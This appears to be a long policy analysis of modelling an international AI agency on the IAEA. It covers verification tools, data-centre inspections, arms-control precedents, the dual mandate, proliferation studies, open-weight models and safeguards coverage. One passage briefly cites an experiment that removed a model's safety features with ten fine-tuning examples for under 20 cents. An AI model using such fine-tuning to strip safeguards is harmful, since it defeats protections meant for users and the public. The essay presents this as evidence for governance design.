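Supporters and critics both tend to judge the IAEA model as a whole. A third group would borrow only the parts that suit AI and find the rest elsewhere. This idea is about as old as the debate. In the summer of 2023, Backovsky and Bryson answered the first critics in an article published by the think tank CIRSD (2023) by asking which nuclear lessons were instructive and where the parallel stopped. That September, Karryl Kim Sagun-Trajano suggested in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) that an AI agency could learn from how the IAEA shares information and trains people in countries with less expertise.

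Many authors in Hatz's review reject copying any single institution. Several would combine functions of the IAEA with those of the UN's climate panel, the International Civil Aviation Organization and CERN, the European physics laboratory. She adds that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

### Krawec's 24 tools

Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) takes this approach furthest. Krawec used to work at the IAEA, according to her FAS biography, *Christina Krawec*. She takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", but objects that critics usually dismiss the whole organisation, on grounds such as weak enforcement, without looking at the particular tools its staff use.

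Krawec examines 24 of the tools the IAEA uses to decide, roughly once a year, whether each country has kept its safeguards obligations. The tools draw on three streams of information. Countries report some of it themselves, inspectors collect some on site, and the rest comes from open sources, the agency's databases and what states reveal about each other. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts compare the streams. A country that left a shipment out of its declaration would also have to hide it from inspectors and count on its trading partner not to reveal it.

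For each tool, she looks for an AI counterpart and asks how hard it would be to build, whether it would need many countries to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could start within a year or would take decades. She discusses three tools at length and rates them very differently.

The IAEA's Open Source Information System gets a high grade. The database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and refreshes twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts, each responsible for certain countries, then spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the tags. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Researchers could build it without permission from any government or company, though Krawec accepts that its coverage would be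 incomplete.

Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium grade. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report every month instead of once a year. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add incident reports and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She expects some companies to agree in the hope of avoiding stricter laws, but they could stop at any time.

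The physical inventory listing, which itemises the nuclear material at a plant for the IAEA's material accounting, gets a low grade. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the chips, servers and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec calls the idea "conceptually sound" but unlikely to happen soon, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

Her grades describe how soon someone could start using each tool and don't account for how much it would reveal. The database would mostly contain what companies and officials had allowed to become public. A hardware inventory would give inspectors a figure to check, so a government worried about a rival's secret training run would probably learn most from it, even though it has the lowest grade. It received that grade because no AI agency exists, so the grade is hardly a reason not to found one.

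Krawec would start with the database. She would also set up a research programme on AI verification inside an existing organisation, possibly the OECD's Global Partnership on AI, before anyone negotiates a new treaty body.

### Tools for inspecting data centres

When a state builds a nuclear plant, IAEA inspectors go to the site and compare the building with the plans the agency has received. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same check for data centres, to make sure nobody has added a hidden room full of undeclared chips.

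Camera surveillance should also carry over from the IAEA, since data centres already have cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that inspectors would install their own and point them at the chips. It also proposes joint monitoring of every entrance, so that nobody could carry chips in or out unseen, and rates such monitoring as highly feasible within two years. For the entrances, it cites as precedent START, a series of arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, rather than the IAEA.

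Inspector visits need no new technology either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and leave gaps between visits. The most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch a developer who is actively deceiving the auditors, is not yet feasible.

An AI agency could not borrow the IAEA's direct measurement of the dangerous thing itself. IAEA inspectors can measure the isotopes in a uranium sample to learn how enriched it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent. An inspector can count centrifuges without knowing how to build one, but testing what a model can do requires an inspector as capable as the model. Design checks, cameras and guarded entrances cover only the building and its hardware. An agency could use them to confirm that every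 chip was in place and still not know whether the model trained on those chips was dangerous.

### Five security agreements compared

An international AI agency could also borrow from other arrangements for controlling dangerous technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four of them.

| Agreement or body | How members check compliance | Where it ran into trouble |
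|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspections, with reports to the Security Council | Iran's secret programme, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties on nuclear arms | Mutual inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
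| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Exchange of information, without inspections | Russia obstructed updates to the lists of controlled goods |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members' own reports, without inspections | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, but some of the strongest powers they describe come from outside the IAEA. If one member of the OPCW accuses another, inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse them, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. The IAEA has to seek a state's agreement before a special inspection. The first START treaty let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain sites on the other's territory, where they could search any vehicle large enough to hide a banned item.

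Intrusive powers have drawbacks. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect commercial secrets and partly because it thought a violator could still hide a programme. AI companies would have similar worries about their models. Wasil and colleagues also doubt that an agency with only a policing role could recruit good technical staff, a problem that American planners foresaw for nuclear inspectors in 1946.

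In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (November 2024), Wasil gives inspectors a different job than Belfield does. Governments would confine research on superintelligence to a joint laboratory, and inspectors would look for anyone attempting it elsewhere. He thinks inspectors can supply information that governments trust, but he is less hopeful about how governments will respond to it. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, no official investigation followed.

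Wasil therefore expects compliance to rise and fall with relations between the great powers, and sees an AI agreement as a way to gain time for safety research. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites seven months after he wrote, which makes his doubts about enforcement look justified. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, likewise concludes that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Better inspection tools would not reduce this problem, whichever body they come from.

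### Safety standards and invited reviews

The IAEA also works on nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents. Here the agency relies mostly on advice and does not depend on catching anyone breaking the rules.

The IAEA publishes safety standards at three levels. According to the agency, the Safety Fundamentals set out the basic objective and principles, the Safety Requirements set out what operators and regulators must do to protect people and the environment, and the Safety Guides recommend how to do it. The IAEA explains that, under its Statute, the standards apply to its own operations and to projects it assists. Elsewhere they are binding only where a state adopts them. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from the British nuclear regulator ONR, says there are more than 200 standards and that countries use them in different ways. Britain has used them as a benchmark when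 revising its own principles.

States have made some safety duties compulsory through separate treaties. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety was the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations, according to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*.

Governments can also invite foreign experts to review their national regulator or a particular plant. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a 12-day mission that the Chinese government requested. The team of 24 included regulators from the United States, Russia and 15 other countries. Russia hosted a mission at its Novovoronezh plant in January 2025, according to the IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar*. Japan hosted a review of its regulator in early 2026, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority published the findings that May in *2026 IRRS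 mission report to Japan from IAEA*.

World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that plants had resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, over 95 per cent of the issues reviewers raised by the time they returned, usually 18 months later. The figure comes from the IAEA, and operators that invite reviewers are probably willing to listen to them. Even so, American regulators have examined China's safety system at China's request, and no one has achieved as much for AI inspections.

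Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, draws lessons for AI from this safety work. According to Hatz, Cha shares the critics' worries about monitoring software and about private companies' leading role. Both problems make the IAEA's safety standards more attractive to borrow, because a company can follow a standard before any government has agreed to inspections, and experts can revise it without renegotiating a treaty.

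Voluntary standards do not restrain rivals who want to cheat. Even a binding ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, did not stop the Soviet Union, which had joined it, from employing more than 50,000 people in a secret weapons programme from 1973 to 1991. Wasil and colleagues describe how the programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. The convention failed to expose the violation because it had no inspectors, and the West learned the programme's scale from two defectors. A voluntary standard would presumably do no better.

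Nuclear operators have a reason to take safety advice, since an accident would ruin their plant. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, so standards and invited reviews could help with both dangers. They have much less reason to disclose a secret project that might put them ahead, so an agency would need stronger tools to uncover one.

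### What nuclear history can teach

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, warns against simple analogies of any kind. She thinks the past offers lessons for AI but no blueprint.

Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority, and several of the people involved thought the bomb would spread whatever they did. Stewart and Cooper both rely on the simpler story. If Röhrlich is right, the lack of an AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima is less of an obstacle to an international AI agency than Stewart thought, but such a disaster might also do less to bring one about than people expect.

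Röhrlich also disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most nuclear crises, she writes, were disputes about where the line lay, and states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. But they could express much of the line in kilograms and enrichment levels, while negotiators for AI would have to start with a rougher measure such as compute.

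Röhrlich's account is a reason for caution in choosing parts of the IAEA on technical merit. States adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. They also had other motives. When US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to limit the spread of weapons, make nuclear technology respectable and shape the new world order. Röhrlich sees a similar contest for leadership among those now writing rules for AI.

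### The questions that divide the three views

Whether to copy the IAEA, reject it or borrow from it depends largely on eight practical questions:

- What would states gain by joining, and would it be enough for a country that thinks it is winning?
- Whom would the agency inspect: a few large developers, or everyone with a capable model?
- What could inspectors count, if they cannot measure a model's abilities directly?
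- What could a state or company hide from them?
- Who would judge whether someone had broken the rules?
- Who would enforce that judgement against a great power or its ally?
- Who would pay for the agency and its experts?
- How fast could governments build it, given how quickly AI is changing?

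## Promoting a technology while policing it

States that let in IAEA inspectors give up some privacy and some control over their own industry, and many of them never wanted a bomb. In return they expect help with reactors, medicine, farming and training. This exchange is the basis for the IAEA's dual mandate, which Belfield would copy for AI. Critics object that help with civilian technology might also help a state build weapons, and that an organisation that promotes a technology might be slow to find fault with it.

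### The nuclear bargain

The exchange goes back to Atoms for Peace, the policy Eisenhower launched in 1953 to help other countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. American officials hoped it would give the United States influence. A 1957 National Security Council report, quoted in Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argued that American leadership in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

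The NPT turned the offer into a treaty commitment. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as a state keeps its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also obliges the parties to share equipment, materials and information as fully as possible, taking into account the needs of developing countries.

Article IV does not list the technologies it covers. Miller reads it as including enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both processes can make material for a bomb, so some critics call Article IV a "giant loophole". Iran has relied on the article to justify its nuclear programme.

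Governments still present the exchange as a good deal for poorer countries. In 2018 Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, gave a speech called *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* to an IAEA conference in Vienna. The speech's subtitle describes such help as "benefits from the nonproliferation regime for the developing world".

### How technical cooperation works

The IAEA calls its aid programme technical cooperation. Under Article XI of the agency's Statute, any member or group of members can ask for help with a project, and must explain the project's purpose and size. The agency may send experts to examine the proposal if the requesting government agrees.

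The Board of Governors then decides whether to approve the project. It must consider whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the country has the plans, money and staff to carry it out, whether the safety standards are good enough, and whether the country could have obtained the money and equipment without the IAEA. It must also share resources fairly and give weight to the needs of poorer regions. If the Board approves the project, the country signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts whatever safeguards are relevant to the project. Voluntary contributions from members pay for most of the programme.

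Much of this work has little to do with reactors. Hospitals use radiation to treat cancer, and farmers use it to breed hardier crops and sterilise insect pests. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, Kelsey Davenport's (2022) review of Röhrlich's history of the agency, mentions the IAEA's help with food shortages and public health, but notes that the public associates it mainly with weapons inspections.

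The bargain links aid and inspection across the membership as a whole more than in any single country. Any member can apply for help, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, and the Statute forbids the agency to attach political conditions to its help that conflict with its own rules. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must admit inspectors even if it has never received a project.

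### Does civilian help spread weapons?

A civilian nuclear programme trains physicists and engineers, and its reactors produce plutonium as a by-product. The programme also gives a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment. Political scientists have tried to determine from data whether such programmes lead to more nuclear weapons.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a threat to their security. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no form of nuclear assistance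 is "proliferation-proof".

Having at least one agreement raised the likelihood of starting a weapons programme by 500 per cent, according to a passage from the article quoted in the magazine The Trumpet. But in Miller's data, a country without a working power reactor started a weapons programme only about once in every 400 years of observation, and six times that rate would still be rare.

Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, emphasises timing more. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he wrote that states become much more likely to want a bomb, and to build one, as they receive more help, particularly if an international crisis follows. Help makes a weapons programme cheaper, and a crisis gives states a reason to pursue one. His cases include American help to Iran before its 1979 revolution, Soviet help to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq, according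 to the publisher's description on the SAU Tech Bookstore site. Neither Libya nor Iraq ever built a bomb, so those two cases are better evidence that help leads states to want a bomb than that it enables them to build one.

Most of that help came directly from other governments. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the steps from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. This is the most direct evidence against the dual mandate, but it concerns only fuel-cycle projects and isn't evidence against other IAEA assistance, such as support for cancer clinics.

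Miller reached a different conclusion about nuclear power. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 such countries never pursued nuclear weapons, among them Japan, Sweden and both Germanys. Only five countries had an energy programme before a weapons programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a reactor running when its weapons programme began.

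In Miller's figures for 1954 to 2000, a country with an energy programme had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20 per cent for a country without one. The difference is consistent with Fuhrmann's argument, but it could also arise because industrialised countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. Miller ran nine statistical models, six of which allowed for differences in wealth and industry. He could not distinguish the effect of energy programmes from zero in any of them, and in seven the estimate was slightly negative. Among countries that sought weapons after 1954, four of the nine with energy programmes obtained them, compared with three of the eight without.

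Miller admits that his tests are weak, because so few countries have ever started a weapons programme. In one of his models, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of starting one. Either that result or a finding of no effect could easily be due to chance.

Miller thinks that nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. A country building reactors deals with foreign companies, accepts safeguards and gives intelligence agencies something to watch. He looked at 60 declassified American assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country also had an energy programme, and 52 per cent of the time if it did not. They were also about three times as likely to overestimate it if the country had an energy programme, so reactors seem to have attracted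 suspicion without making the assessments much more accurate.

Energy programmes also give suppliers leverage over their customers. Most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting on American demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, partly for fear of losing nuclear supplies. The pressure did not always work. South Africa, India and Pakistan used their energy programmes to justify plants that later made bomb material, and the United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests took priority.

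The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Fuhrmann counted agreements while Miller counted reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller suggests that a power programme attracts more attention than a small aid project and that losing it hurts more. A government that loses a few IAEA projects keeps its trained scientists and its electricity.

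Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already wants the option of building a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements and ask for help with the fuel cycle, so some of the link that Fuhrmann, Brown and Kaplow found may come from weapons ambitions leading to assistance, rather than the reverse. Researchers cannot assign assistance at random to settle this. Jacques Hymans (2011) even argues, from the history of Yugoslavia, that civilian cooperation can seriously hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons, though one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

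The evidence suggests that the risk depends on the kind of help. Suppliers can monitor a reactor that runs on imported fuel and cut off its fuel if necessary, but they cannot take back what a scientist has learned.

### Does promotion weaken the inspectors?

The other complaint is that the IAEA has a conflict of interest, because it both promotes nuclear technology and polices its use. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974. Congress gave regulation to a separate body, largely because critics thought one agency should not do both jobs.

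Patrick Roberts has asked whether safeguards would still work if nuclear power grew. He writes that having several goals sometimes slows the IAEA's adoption of new inspection tools, and that it is unclear which goal should come first. He does not accuse inspectors of hiding violations to protect the industry.

Opponents of nuclear power make a more serious charge, that the IAEA can veto World Health Organization (WHO) research on radiation. They base this on an agreement the IAEA made with the WHO in 1959, under Article XVI of its Statute. If either body plans a programme in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The two may also limit what they share to protect confidential information. Opponents blame the agreement for official estimates of deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which they consider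 far too low.

The WHO denies that the agreement restricts it. The duty to consult applies equally to both organisations, and the text preserves the WHO's right to carry out all kinds of health work, including research. The WHO seems to be right about the law, since a duty to consult does not give the IAEA a veto. But the wording cannot show whether WHO officials have ever avoided a subject to prevent conflict with the IAEA, and that suspicion would be hard to dispel as long as the IAEA has a mandate to promote nuclear energy.

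Defenders of the dual mandate reply that the inspectorate depends on the agency's promotional work. Developing countries have a large share of the votes in the General Conference, and most of them have little or no nuclear industry to inspect. Without technical cooperation, they would be paying for inspections that mainly protect others. Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, whom Nicholas Miller quotes, add that the people who run a successful nuclear industry want good relations with foreign suppliers and regulators, which makes them more willing to cooperate with inspections.

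This defence is plausible, but it supports only some kinds of promotion. Cancer treatment and crop research can keep poorer members just as interested as fuel-cycle projects can, with much less risk. The conflict of interest is also greater in safety than in weapons inspection, because publishing alarming research on radiation may harm nuclear power in general, while counting uranium honestly does not.

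### What an AI agency could offer

AI companies need no international body to promote their products, so an AI agency could drop promotion from the IAEA's dual mandate and instead offer poorer countries access to the technology. It would still need to offer something valuable enough to persuade them to accept inspections. The likely incentives are computing power, the use of advanced models, safety tools and training.

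Computing power is AI's closest match to nuclear fuel. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips AI needs, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. The paper puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about three quarters and China's at about 15 per cent. An agency that gave members time on shared machines could see roughly how much they used and could cut off a member that broke the rules, much as the United States could threaten to cut off Taiwan's fuel. If the agency shipped chips instead, it would lose much of that control and have more sites to inspect.

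Access to advanced models could work in a similar way if the models stayed on the developer's computers. The supplier could then monitor their use and withdraw access. But an AI agency would depend on companies or their governments to provide the models. The IAEA's planned bank of nuclear material also relied on donors, and it never became central to the IAEA's work.

Safety tools, such as tests for dangerous abilities and software for monitoring models, would be the least risky technology for an agency to share. They would also give it little leverage, because it would want every country to have them, including countries that had broken the rules, and so could hardly threaten to take them away.

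Training would also be difficult to withdraw, and Fuhrmann's finding about nuclear scientists is a reason to consider what the training covers. Teaching officials to evaluate a model is presumably safer than teaching engineers to build one. Teaching officials would also let poorer countries help run the agency, which Gomes considers essential.

### A share in running the system

Gomes focuses mainly on open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Most countries cannot train a powerful model themselves, and adapting someone else's is one of the few ways they can have AI under their own control. Gomes argues that banning open-weight models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign cloud companies and unsupervised copies. One network smuggled at least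 $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under a year before American prosecutors broke it up.

He would leave the models open and put the controls in the chips. The chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size and would have to confirm regularly that they were following the rules. A chip that missed a check would lose some of its abilities. An international body similar to the IAEA would set standards and investigate suspicious patterns, and a country that kept breaking the rules could lose access to shared computing power. Like the IAEA, this body would rely on governments to impose export controls.

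Gomes would give poorer countries a role in governance as well as access. Regional authorities, under organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur, would check compliance and settle disputes. Smaller countries would pool their experts, and development banks or special funds would pay for governed chips in hospitals, schools and farming services. Otherwise, he warns, poorer countries would be using a system of control they had no part in governing. Supporters of an AI agency have tended to treat these countries as recipients of benefits. A share in the inspections might matter more than those benefits to governments that resent the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

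He acknowledges most of the gaps in his plan. Older chips without the controls would remain in use for years. Governments could turn the controls against political opponents or commercial rivals, so he would require several parties to authorise any shutdown. He also calls the comparison with the IAEA functional rather than literal.

### Why open models weaken the bargain

In 1970, a country that wanted a power reactor had to find a supplier, and the supplier could insist on inspections. Governments today have little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for a capable AI model, because they can download one or buy access cheaply from a company. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, according to Gomes, and free software lets people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. He also cites an estimate that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5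 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

Publishing a model's weights also takes away the agency's power to punish. It cannot recall a file once someone has copied it, and the user may have removed the safety features. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety features with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used a commercial service that let customers adapt a closed model, so keeping the weights secret is not enough by itself, although it does leave the company able to close the account.

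The bargain would become stronger if developers restricted access to their most capable models. A government might then accept considerable inspection in exchange for a model that could find weaknesses in its power grid before an attacker did. The supplier could withdraw access at any time. Miller's evidence suggests that nuclear power proved less dangerous than its critics feared because countries using it similarly relied on their suppliers and were open to inspection.

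This would work only while the restricted models remained well ahead of the free ones. If a downloadable model could do the same job a year later, many governments would wait. Some would prefer a weaker model anyway, since relying on a foreign company means sending it their data and trusting it not to cut them off in a dispute. Gomes wants poorer countries to escape this dependence, but it is what gives an agency its influence.

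Suppliers would also have to act together. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's facilities, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the same rule until 1992, 22 years after the NPT came into force. Before then, a buyer could look for a less demanding seller. With AI, a single company or government that offered a comparable model without conditions could undercut the arrangement.

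Even a successful bargain of AI access in exchange for inspections would mostly bring in countries that do not build frontier AI. That would be useful because it would leave developers fewer places to escape oversight. The United States and China already have the chips and models, so an offer of access gives neither a reason to admit inspectors. The NPT's promise of help with civilian nuclear technology had the same limit, since it gave the five nuclear-weapon states little that they lacked.

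## Which states and companies would be inspected

The NPT does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to admit a single inspector. That duty falls on the states that promised not to build a bomb. The IAEA had three types of safeguards agreement in force in 2024:

| Type of agreement | States | What it covers | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | For 75 states, all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 92, it could say this only of the material they had declared. For 15, it drew no conclusion |
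| Item-specific | 3 (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Material, facilities and other items named in the agreement | The named items stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary-offer | 5 (China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States) | Material in facilities that the IAEA selects from the state's own list | The material stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |

In June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* notes that Guinea and Somalia brought comprehensive agreements into force in 2026.

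### What the nuclear-weapon states offer

Liou's *Legally bound* explains that under a voluntary-offer agreement, a state decides which facilities are eligible for inspection, and the IAEA may choose some of them to inspect. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the United States leaves out any site with "direct national security significance", and its agreement allows it to add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The Arms Control Association reports that all five states with voluntary-offer agreements have also signed Additional Protocols. These protocols do not turn a voluntary offer into a comprehensive agreement.

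The IAEA inspects few of the facilities that nuclear-weapon states offer. The United States has listed more than 250 facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as open to inspection. Inspectors have visited 12 of them since 1980, and the IAEA has selected none for inspection since 2010, although four still send it accounts of their nuclear material. According to the NRC, the agency usually picks facilities that are involved in international trade, that let it improve methods for use in other countries, or that the US government has asked it to inspect.

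In 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states together had ten facilities that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material, according to a list on the website Hiroshima for Peace. China's two were a power reactor and an enrichment plant. Russia and the United States had one storage site each. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency does not publish how many inspections it makes in the nuclear-weapon states.

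The IAEA has a sensible reason for inspecting nuclear-armed states less. If a country already has hundreds of warheads, other governments learn very little from proof that it has not diverted uranium from a power station. Inspectors can do more good in countries where diverted uranium might lead to a first bomb.

The voluntary offers had a political purpose. DTIRP, a US Defense Department programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections, credits the American and British offers with helping to win over the major industrial states without nuclear weapons. Those states had feared that inspections would burden their own nuclear industries while American and British competitors were exempt.

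### India, Israel and Pakistan

India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed it. Their agreements with the IAEA are of a type used before the NPT, and inspectors see only the facilities each state declares for inspection, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The 1965 rules behind these agreements, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, bind a state only once it has an agreement in force and only as far as that agreement includes them. A state can therefore make material for bombs at a plant outside its agreement without violating the agreement.

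An item-specific agreement is stricter than a comprehensive one for the items it does cover. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, a state may not use those items to further "any military purpose", which would rule out submarine fuel, a use that NPT safeguards allow.

### What the same pattern would mean for AI

Unequal coverage suited the NPT because the treaty's main aim was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. But supporters of an AI agency mostly want to check that the most advanced developers are working safely. Those developers are American and Chinese, and by Gomes's figures the two countries have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity.

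An agency that copied the nuclear pattern would therefore have broad access to countries with almost no frontier AI, while in the United States and China it would see only the data centres their governments chose to show. A government could offer a site that runs chatbots for customers and leave out the one that trains new models. It could also withdraw a data centre from inspection before a sensitive training run.

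The pattern would make more sense if the aim were only to keep frontier AI from spreading to other countries. But then nobody outside the United States and China would check the projects most likely to produce the dangers that supporters describe, such as a permanent loss of human control.

Partial agreements could still be useful. An American offer to open a few data centres might make inspections easier for countries such as Japan or the United Arab Emirates to accept, as the nuclear offers did in the 1960s, even if China learned little from it. An item-specific agreement could also accompany a sale of chips, with inspectors visiting only the data centre that received them. But the buyer could move its ordinary work to the inspected chips and use its other chips for a secret project, so inspectors would learn more about the chips that were sold than about the buyer's intentions.

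An AI agency would also have to decide how much to ask of countries with no frontier AI. The IAEA faced the same question with states that have little or no nuclear material. About 100 of them have a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the normal procedure. Under the original version, as Liou describes, the IAEA could not receive a state's declarations or send inspectors into the field. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and restored both powers in a revised text, but each state has to accept the change. Nearly 20 years later, 15 states still had the old version, and the IAEA drew no conclusion for those 15 in 2024.

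A country can install chips faster than it can build reactors. A country that was exempt from inspection because it had no large data centres could become one of Belfield's "compute havens" within a few years, so an AI agency would need to make any exemption end automatically once a country had more than a set amount of compute.

### Inspection between rivals

The START treaties are a counterexample to the claim that a superpower will never open its most sensitive sites to inspectors. Under these treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's missile bases. Each side gave the other the same access, so neither had the privileges that the NPT gives to nuclear-weapon states. Panda and McKeon distinguish this kind of verification from IAEA safeguards.

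This model differs from the IAEA's because the inspectors work for the rival government and report to it, rather than to an international agency and its board. Everyone else has to trust what the two sides tell them, and the arrangement lasts only as long as both want it. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in 2022, and New START, the last of the treaties, expired in February 2026. The United States and China have never had such a treaty with each other.

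The two models can also work together. Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA inspects both countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats its members more equally, because its inspectors have the same rights in the United States and China as in any other member state. Both precedents involved weapons that the governments had decided to give up, or at least not to build. Neither the United States nor China has decided to give up frontier AI, so START, which regulated weapons that both sides meant to keep, is a closer precedent.

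Belfield's plan for a joint AI project would start with American allies and leave agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last phase. If the US government agreed, his agency would at least inspect the leading American companies, which is more than an agency modeled on the IAEA would do.

### Reaching private companies through their governments

The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, which own their countries' nuclear plants or license the companies that run them. Many American plants are private. Federal regulations require their operators to comply with the US agreement with the IAEA, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees safeguards at their sites, according to its *IAEA Safeguards*. A company that turned an inspector away would break American law, so the IAEA does not need a contract with each company.

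Private ownership is therefore a smaller difference between the two technologies than critics suggest. Licensing is a bigger one, because a nuclear operator needs a licence before it can start, while an American company can train a frontier model without a federal licence. If such a company refused to admit an international inspector, the US government would have to identify a law the company had broken before it could act against it.

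States with comprehensive agreements also have a national or regional accounting authority, which compiles the figures that inspectors check. Euratom, the European nuclear body, did this work for Britain until Brexit. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Britain signed a new agreement with the IAEA in June 2018, and its own regulator, ONR, took over on the last day of 2020.

Countries with less experience need help to build such an authority. The IAEA has run a training programme for them since 2020, and a new round in 2024 included Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

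An AI counterpart would have to know where the large data centres are, who is using them and what large training runs companies are planning. It would need legal power to demand records and to bring foreign inspectors onto private property. The national AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates, but their job is to test models, so keeping accounts of chips and training runs would be new work for them.

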